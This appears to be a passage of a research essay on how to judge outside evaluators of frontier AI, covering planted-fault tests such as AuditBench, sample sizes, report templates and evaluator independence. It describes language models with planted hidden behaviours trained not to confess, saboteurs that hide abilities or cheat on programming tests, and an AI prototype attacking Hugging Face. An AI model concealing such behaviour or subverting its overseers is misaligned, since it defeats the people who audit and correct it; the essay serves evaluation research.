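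The automated tester's own summary and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage, but the tester left that evidence out when it combined thousands of conversations into a report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A planted-fault test should therefore cover the whole evaluation, including the people who read the results and write the report. This test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

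Concealment can make faults much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which evaluators who could only prompt the models and read their answers could not identify the ones that hid their abilities.

### Fifty-six faulty models

Testing on a single faulty model shows little about which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 faulty models. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was correct.

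| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A way to alter the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Extra tools often failed to help because the agent did not use them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the unusual prompting methods, the agent never tried it. In other runs the agent used a tool and found relevant evidence, such as signs that a model was thinking about the format of programming contests, but did not work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. This supports the view that access does not guarantee a good evaluation.

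The best tool also depended on the fault. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 17. With Petri's results, it identified the concern for animals in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. For one version of a model that criticised AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 with the best tools. An evaluator's score should therefore be broken down by type of fault, because two evaluators with the same average may miss different faults.

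How the researchers planted the fault mattered as much as the agent's tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a tester could change an evaluator's score by more than a factor of two without changing the list of faults.

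The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model would probably find more. The rates are better for comparing tools than for predicting what a good evaluator would achieve. None of these studies gives a score for any organisation that now evaluates frontier models.

A tester also has to check that the planted fault is there. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) examined smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. If the other six had no fault, a perfect evaluator would score 54% on that set. In a similar case at the Houston laboratory, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated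 it.

### How many faults a fair comparison needs

Suppose one evaluator finds 60% of faults and another finds 80%. The number of planted faults that each must face before a tester can reliably tell them apart is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, which means that two equally good evaluators would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.6 and 0.8:

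n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 82, so each evaluator needs about 80 faults. The number rises steeply as the difference between evaluators shrinks. About 20 faults are enough to distinguish an evaluator that finds 40% from one that finds 80%, but distinguishing 70% from 80% takes about 290.

Giving both evaluators the same faults can reduce the number of faults needed to compare them. About 40 shared faults are enough if the weaker evaluator finds nothing that the stronger one misses, but sharing doesn't reduce the number needed if their successes are unrelated.

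The formula treats every fault as a separate piece of evidence, but the 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, in four versions each. An evaluator that thinks to check for flattery will probably find it in all four versions. If results on the four versions had a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would provide about as much evidence as 22 independent faults (56 ÷ [1 + 3 × 0.5]). Repeating the test with the same models would show how consistent an evaluator is but would not add new faults.

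Most published games are much too small to rank anyone.

| Test | Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams on one model | 3 of 4 teams | 19–99% |
| Anthropic, automated tester on planted behaviours | 7 of 10 behaviours | 35–93% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with automated tester | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 29–100% |

A larger test may be more practical than it sounds. Treutlein's researcher spent an average of 24 minutes on each model, once the automated conversations were ready. At that rate, testing 80 faulty and 80 clean models would take 64 hours, less than two working weeks. Finding subtle faults would take much longer, and somebody would still have to train and check the 80 faulty models.

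### From planted faults to real ones

Suppose an evaluator does well on a large enough test. It follows that the evaluator would find a similar share of real faults, and that its warnings deserve attention, only if four premises hold:

1. The planted faults resemble real ones.
2. The evaluator cannot tell a test from an ordinary job.
3. The evaluator works equally hard on both.
4. The score takes account of false alarms.

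The resemblance between planted faults and naturally occurring ones is the hardest property to establish. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose fault developed gradually, because narrow retraining changes a small part of the model and leaves recognisable traces. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism* (researchers' term for a model with a planted fault), found that the planting process can also make a fault harder to detect. They used a gentler method to train new versions of 80 models, keeping each model's hidden decision rule. The original versions had lost some of their ability to converse, and their written reasoning had become less natural. One tool for reading a model's internal workings improved most on the models whose new versions regained the most general ability.

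Planted faults can be easier or harder to find than real ones, so a tester cannot correct the score by assuming an error in one direction. The test can still serve as a minimum standard. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency testing to checking an instrument's calibration, since a pass does not guarantee accurate work in the field but a failure undermines any claim to accuracy. This is a good argument for using planted faults to exclude weak evaluators, as long as the tester has shown that somebody competent can find the faults. It is a much weaker argument for claiming that an evaluator finds 80% of real problems.

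Testers could also use faults that nobody planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several exchanges, and Qwen3.6, a Chinese model, sometimes pretends to have run computer code. Kane and colleagues used both to test a new auditing method, in which they retrain a small part of a model on examples of a suspected fault and see whether it learns the fault unusually easily. When 5% of the adjustable parameters were trained, Qwen showed 64% of the full effect for pretending to run code, but none for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in it. Using natural faults avoids doubts about whether planted faults resemble real ones, but an evaluator may have read about them. Natural faults may also be easier to find than those that remain hidden, because someone has already found them. Planted faults are similarly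 limited to those that testers can imagine.

Evaluators in the published AI games knew they were being tested. Even in a blind test, they might recognise a model with a planted fault from traces of its retraining, especially if they had access to its internals. Houston's laboratory made recognising tests part of its programme. Analysts who correctly identify a test case get a coffee-shop gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. AI evaluators could likewise state after each job how likely they think it was a test. If they find far more faults in the jobs they suspected, the tester should rely on the results from the jobs they did not suspect.

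Unequal effort can distort the score in either direction. An evaluator might assign its best people to a test that affects its reputation, as laboratories seem to do, or give a practice exercise less time than a real evaluation. People who know that a fault exists also keep looking after a week of finding nothing, when on an ordinary job they may reasonably conclude that the model is sound. Comparing the hours and computing power used on tests and on real jobs would reveal some of these differences, and including models without planted faults would prevent evaluators from knowing whether there is a fault to find.

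AuditBench has no clean models and allows ten guesses, so wrong guesses carry no penalty. An evaluator who had read its list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and score 71% without examining a model, well above the best tool. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes a better design, used in Houston, in which 89 of 317 blind samples contained no alcohol. Distinguishing a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 20% requires about 75 clean models per evaluator.

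False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors at one cut-off flagged 51% of deliberately flawed research projects and 31% of sound ones. At these rates, if only 1% of real projects were flawed, about 98% of flagged projects would be sound.

### Why blind tests are hard to run inside a developer

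A blind test of an AI evaluator needs the developer's help, because only the developer can present a faulty model as its next release. The evaluator must also be unable to recognise the test with the access it has. Houston's analysts recognised test cases from handwriting that was too neat, consecutive case numbers and fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. In one case the evidence record showed that the quality staff had handled the item. An embedded evaluator could examine training logs, earlier versions and internal documents, or ask the developer's engineers, so the access that improves a real evaluation also makes a blind test harder to disguise.

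The Houston programme needed the police to provide case numbers, discarded evidence and officers' names. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. A developer would have to tell a similar number of people about the test, train a convincing faulty model and keep that model from doing damage. It would also have to give the evaluator extra time, since an evaluator with three days of access cannot spend one of them on the faulty model without neglecting the real one.

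The developer has an interest in the result, so it could plant easy faults for an evaluator it likes and nearly undetectable ones for an evaluator it wants to discredit, or warn one of them in advance. Houston's test cases come from a quality division separate from the laboratory's sections. For AI, an outside body would have to choose the faults and keep the answers, while the developer did the training.

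Someone must also make sure that a test result isn't reported as a real one. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, lists this risk among the main obstacles to blind testing. An evaluator that discovered planted sabotage might alert a government or publish a warning before anyone told it that the sabotage was a test. The outside body could hold a sealed description of the fault and reveal it once the evaluator had submitted its draft. It would need to reveal the description earlier if the evaluator wanted to raise an urgent alarm.

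Even with a willing developer, data would accumulate slowly. Houston aims for blind cases to make up 5% of its workload. At that rate, an evaluator that examined ten models a year would receive one planted model every two years and would need 160 years to examine 80 of them.

Planting faults in records would be much faster than training a dangerous model to test the evaluator on. If an evaluator reads thousands of logs of a model's work inside the company, the tester could alter 80 of them and count both misses and false alarms within a single evaluation. This would measure how well the evaluator recognises problems in the logs, but not whether it can provoke a model into revealing them.

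## What a published report lets a reader check

Without blind tests on planted faults, most people who rely on an AI evaluation have to judge it by the published report. They can at least measure how complete the report is, meaning how much it discloses of the information needed to judge the work. This requires only public documents. Cotra (2026) also argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether evaluators investigated well if they publish only a verdict. Having to explain their evidence and methods would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

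### What the reader needs to know

Suppose a model answers only 40 of 100 virology questions correctly, and a report concludes from this that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. The score measures how well the model answers questions, so the reader needs the evaluator's reasons for thinking it also shows how much the model could help a novice. The reader also needs to know what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, and whether the evaluator chose that score before seeing the results.

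The conclusion also depends on which version of the model the evaluator tested and whether its safeguards were on. If they were, the model may have refused questions it could have answered. Limited access or effort by the evaluator can also make a model look less capable than it is. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, companies sometimes test a model without crucial tools or record low scores caused by formatting errors that real users could fix.

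A model's score of 40% would be alarming if expert virologists averaged 25% on the same questions, even though it sounds low. The score is also uncertain, because with 100 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting such intervals for almost all evaluations and gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. Two equally good models, each given a separate set of 100 questions, would differ by at least four points nearly half the time.

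The report should also list any questions or runs that the evaluator left out, and explain the developer's part in the work, such as whether it chose the questions, paid for the evaluation or asked for changes to the draft. Readers also need to know when the conclusion stops applying. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

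Readers have to take much of a published report on trust. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Audrey Tang, 2026) points out that no outsider can confirm that the evaluator tested the system the public uses, or that a transcript is complete. It contrasts this with software in which each component has a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers could also publish a hash of the tested model, but this would reassure users only if someone could check which file the developer's servers were running.

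### Reporting templates and standards

Several groups have turned lists like this into templates. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for any AI audit, based on 25 earlier works. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The auditors must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

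STREAM, also from 2025, is a much more technical checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 items include the number of questions, how graders marked the answers and how well human experts performed. The two templates overlap little. A report could meet every item in STREAM without revealing who paid the evaluator, whereas Audit Cards leaves the technical details of each kind of test to other guidance. An outside evaluation of a model's knowledge of biology would need both templates.

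| Template or standard | Written for | A distinctive requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Any AI audit | How the auditors were chosen and paid |
| STREAM | Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests | What result would have falsified the conclusion |
| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | Outside evaluators | The terms on which the evaluator worked |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose AI | Evidence that a test is sound, applies outside the test setting and is reproducible |
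| NIST AI 800-2, US government guidance | Organisations that test AI models | A protocol that allows fair comparison between models |
| The international network's best practice | Third-party evaluators using existing automated tests | A precise definition, fixed in advance, of what the test should measure |

AEF-1 already has some users besides Transluce. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio follows it in all its model assessments, with additions of its own.

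The last three entries in the table mainly concern how to do the work, and only partly what to publish. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, says evaluators should always mark every model's answers by the same rules, but may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do. If they adjust the prompts as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader with that record could see whether the evaluator had tried equally hard with every model.

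The network's guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, so much of what METR and Apollo Research do falls outside it. The network refers evaluators of agents to NIST AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR, among other sources.

### What researchers found when they scored real reports

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, against their template. A report got 2 for covering a component comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from Apollo Research, METR and government AI institutes. The averages below for those seven are recalculated from the individual scores.

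| Component | All 20 reports | 7 by outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| What was evaluated | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 | 0.00 |

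The outside evaluators were better than developers at admitting the limits of their work, but none of their seven reports explained how the evaluator was chosen or paid, and only three gave even minimal information about access. Readers most need to know these things about an outside evaluator because they affect what it could see and whether it was free to be critical. These omissions do not mean that anyone had a conflict of interest, but a reader would have had to look elsewhere to find out.

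Evaluators seem to have become more open about the terms of their work since early 2025. Transluce announced the terms of its pilot at OpenAI before starting work. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work there, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Scoring the reports from these pilots against the same template would show whether the evaluators stay this open once they have results to publish.

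Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to developers' reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so typical reports were probably worse. Some of STREAM's items are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

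Between them, though, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items, so each developer could have improved a lot by copying the other two. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no scores for human experts, while the other two developers did the reverse. None of the three published an example question or a full account of how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and none said what results would have changed their conclusions.

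Two of these gaps could have misled readers about the danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outperformed them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the experts had faced a harder answer format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

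OpenAI's report gave both o3 and an older model, o1, 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to tell the two models apart, and the report did not warn readers of that possibility.

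Scores for completeness have their own errors. Reed and colleagues found they could not avoid subjective judgement, even with a detailed rubric. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They also invited the developers' safety teams to object. The process was careful, but the agreed scores do not show how often the two scorers differed at first. Kappa calculated from their original scores would help a reader decide whether 11 items out of 20 is really better than 8 out of 22. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, so a test by scorers who did not help write it would be more convincing.

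### A well-documented test of the wrong thing

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Whether a better score means a safer model depends on the tests' construct validity (how well they measure what they are said to measure), which full documentation cannot guarantee.

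Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, illustrate the problem with GPQA, a respected set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 85%, and publishes the model version, every prompt and transcript, the experts' score and a margin of error of about three percentage points. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that people might base on such a score:

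- *The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences.* The score mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to similar exams.
- *The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences.* This needs more evidence. The test has no questions on medicine or engineering, for example, and multiple-choice questions may miss deeper analysis.
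- *The model can reason at graduate level.* The score largely fails to support this. The developer would need to show that the test covers different types of reasoning, that its results agree with those of other reasoning tests, and that the ability extends to problems outside science.

The developer could cut the margin of error to about one point by using ten times as many questions, but the score would be no better as evidence of general reasoning. The developer could also get a perfect score for documenting the test while making the broadest of these claims in its announcement. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and others might rate the claims differently, but the difference between answering science questions and reasoning in general is hard to deny. This difference matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark results to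 classify the risk of AI models.

This problem may be worse for safety tests. Cotra notes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A developer could publish every transcript from such a benchmark and still leave readers unsure how the model behaves outside the benchmark.

The scoring method can also distort what a test measures. The international network warns that automatic scoring favours whatever a machine can easily mark, which may only stand in for what the evaluator cares about. It advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. A non-specialist scoring a report can check that the evaluator did this and that the report contains an argument linking the test to the claim, but only an expert in the subject can judge whether the argument is good.

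### Confirming or refuting claims one by one

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes an arrangement that would make this link easier to see. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, then publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a similar practice called confirmation, which examines how a developer conducted its own assessment and whether its conclusions are well supported.

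A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The claims restate the four questions that Apollo's team is now examining at OpenAI. For example, developers must be able to say that the model never attempted to subvert their control during internal use, and that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so.

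A report organised around these claims is easier to grade because the reader knows in advance that each claim needs a verdict and supporting evidence. A missing verdict is obvious, whereas an evaluator writing a general review can skip an awkward question without anyone noticing. Readers can also compare two evaluators' verdicts on the same claim, or check a verdict against later events.

Some claims are much easier to grade than others. A single log of attempted subversion would refute the claim about internal use. To confirm it, an evaluator would have to search the company's records and report how many it searched and how reliably it could recognise an attempt. If the evaluator examined 3,000 randomly chosen records and found nothing, up to about one record in 1,000 could still contain an attempt, which could mean 1,000 attempts in a company with a million records. The evaluator should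 then report that it found no evidence against the claim, and include this upper limit. The claim about tests is vaguer, since two evaluators could reasonably disagree about which tests count as strong.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that evaluators should focus on developers' claims at this stage. She argues that these claims are too general and imprecise to verify cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather evaluators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many different ways and publish as much of it as they can.

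Her objection is good when the developer writes the claims, because an evaluator could confirm all of them without examining the main danger. It is weaker against Apollo's list, which an outside organisation wrote and which sets a higher standard than a developer might choose for itself. But that list covers only subversion, and evaluators will also find problems that nobody thought to write a claim about. The most useful report would probably give a verdict on each claim from a common list, publish the evidence, and describe anything else the evaluator found in a separate section.

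### Whether a complete report means good work

An evaluator can describe weak work in full. Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting, so a report would get full marks for the item on review if its authors said that nobody had reviewed their work and justified this. Likewise, an evaluator who spent an afternoon running an unsuitable test could meet most of STREAM's items by describing the test accurately.

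Complete reports are evidence of good work only if careful evaluators publish them more often than careless ones do. Suppose half of all evaluators are careful, and 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones publish complete reports. An evaluator with a complete report then has a 67% chance of being careful, which is better than 50% but not enough to rely on. Nobody knows the real percentages.

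A complete report makes it easier for other people to find mistakes. Because OpenAI reported the answer format it had used for the virology test, Reed and colleagues could explain why o3 had seemed no better than o1. If OpenAI had left the format out, readers would have had less reason to question the result. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident has an appendix on its methods but omits the prompts and code. Outsiders can use the published evidence to challenge METR's reasoning, but they cannot rerun its analysis exactly.

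A careful evaluator may have to publish a report with little detail because some material must stay secret. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators would withhold dangerous material and also some harmless test questions, so that later models cannot train on those questions. Evaluators can often publish a substitute, such as an account of how they built and checked the dataset, or one example question with the dangerous details removed. Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge had only 33 questions, and readers could not tell whether they required the model to recall facts or to plan. Reed and colleagues think readers would have learned much more about the test from a single example.

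Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) sorts the details of biological evaluations into three tiers. The public can see the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks can also see full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and detailed results. Only a few recipients can see private datasets and specific weaknesses in the model. An evaluator that responsibly withholds details under these tiers might lose marks for completeness. STREAM's scoring rules allow for this by counting an item as met if the developer explains that the omitted details are sensitive and a third party attests to the item.

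A cleared reviewer, meaning an expert with permission to see the secret material, could provide that attestation for a whole report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. But board members and executives have an interest in the result, and few of them could judge a virology test. The reviewer should come from outside both the developer and the evaluator, and should score the public and full versions against the same template. If the public version met 9 of 23 items and the full version met 21, readers would know that secrecy explained most of the gaps. If the full version met only 10, they would know that it had most of the same gaps as the public one.

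The reviewer should also publish a list of the missing items with a reason for each, because readers of a redacted document can't tell whether something was removed because it was dangerous to publish or because it embarrassed the developer. Reading one report would take far less work than repeating the tests, and it wouldn't require access to the evaluator's files, as an inspection would. However, the reviewer would have to assume that the complete report was truthful, and readers would have to trust the reviewer. In biology, the few people with the right expertise and clearance may well have worked with the evaluator before, so the reviewer also needs to disclose any such ties in the published statement.

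## Whether evaluators are free to report what they find

A report can complete every item in a template and still leave out the worst problem the evaluator found. Under DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, an unreported problem counts the same as an undetected one.

Auditors call the freedom to report findings "independence." Independence in form concerns the evaluator's ties, such as its owners, its sources of income and any staff who used to work for the developer. Independence in contract concerns what the developer may veto, redact or delay. Independence in conduct concerns what the evaluator publishes when a finding would hurt the developer or the evaluator's chance of further work. Anyone with the documents can check form and contract. Conduct matters most, but it is harder to check because outsiders seldom learn what an evaluator left out.

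### Who pays the inspector

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands. One large auditing company carried out all the inspections, checking for breaches of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety. Its auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection than when the brand did. They also recorded fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training.

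Nobody assigned the payer at random, so the factories that paid may have been better run. A change in how credit-rating agencies charged gives a cleaner comparison. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's, which had been charging investors, did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so differences between the companies can't explain the results. Moody's ratings were higher on average until 1974. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

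Competition can make the pressure worse. In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions and the state limits the price, so a garage can't easily attract drivers by charging less. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. In California, Hubbard (2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

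An AI evaluator has only about half a dozen developers as potential customers, so it risks more of its business by criticising one than a garage with thousands of customers does by failing a car. More evaluators are also competing for the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become the approved evaluators of AI systems, with contractors such as Booz Allen already testing models for clients. More competition would probably make evaluations cheaper and faster, but it could also reward leniency as long as developers choose their evaluators, as plants chose their auditors in Gujarat.

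### How much one client may matter

Accounting rules limit the share of its income that an audit firm may get from one client. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that receives more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running must have an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must normally resign. Britain has a stricter limit, under which a firm must give up the audit if it expects one listed client to regularly provide more than 10% of its income.

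An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to meet either the 15% or the 10% limit. If the six companies that signed the White House accord paid it equal fees, each would provide 16.7% of its income. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and at least eleven to stay under 10%. To keep each developer's share at 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its income elsewhere if it had six developers as clients, and 90% if it had one.

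A large consultancy such as Accenture would easily meet a limit on the share of its revenue that comes from one client, but so would Arthur Andersen have. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The fees mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge, which a firm-wide limit does not reflect. Dependence on a client also does not always make auditors lenient. Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that the largest American firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that were large relative to the local office, perhaps because a scandal at such a client would do the most damage to the firm's reputation.

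An evaluator funded by donations rather than fees can still depend on a developer for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it used free tokens (computing credit for running Anthropic's models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Measured by income, METR's dependence on Anthropic would be close to zero. A more informative measure would be the share of an evaluator's published work that needed one developer's permission. If six of an evaluator's ten reports in a year used confidential material from the same company, it would depend on that company for 60% of its output, even if the company paid it nothing.

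### What the 2026 contracts allow

Evaluators have recently gained more freedom to publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that evaluators could publish tests of a released model without permission, but needed approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of their work its own safety documents included. The terms of three current arrangements give the developer less control over conclusions, but still a lot of control over evidence.

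| Arrangement | What the developer may redact, or ask to redact | What the evaluator may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
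| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI's contracts also restrict which subjects evaluators can publish on. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. This is a serious restriction, because a prototype that OpenAI had not meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator that found a warning sign in such a model could not have told the public. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is to receive Transluce's full findings. That is better than telling no one, but a committee that oversees the company isn't a substitute for outside readers.

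According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. The rule on contact with employees is harder to defend. NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem that managers were ignoring would therefore have to let the company know first. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

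Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Computer security researchers routinely give software makers such a period, often 90 days, so that attackers can't use a flaw before it is fixed. That is a good reason to delay publishing a method for defeating a model's safeguards, but not a finding that a company underestimated a risk, which gives attackers nothing to use. Any delay also needs a fixed end, since the developer may replace the model before the report appears.

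The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 offers a standard for judging these terms. Its conditions for independence include:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.
- The evaluator should have full editorial control and direct, unfiltered contact with the developer's board.
- Redaction should follow a process with a time limit, and should protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
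- The developer should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off funding.

Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce are among the signatories, so some of the people asking for these protections would benefit from them. Even so, the conditions are close to what accountants already expect. Transluce's terms meet the condition about the board, but a ban on publishing anything about internal models goes well beyond protecting particular secrets. The rules on ownership may also become harder to meet. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

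Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest condition to meet. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report while still negotiating access for its second, which could influence what it reports even if OpenAI makes no threats.

### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

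For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

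The redactions left the conclusions intact, even though some were awkward for Anthropic. In its review published the same day, METR reported that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July. If Anthropic had wanted to use redactions to hide bad news, this finding would have been an obvious one to remove. This is fairly good evidence that METR could report a problem once it had found one.

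It is much weaker evidence that METR was right, because outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, so readers lose more by having to trust METR's judgment than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

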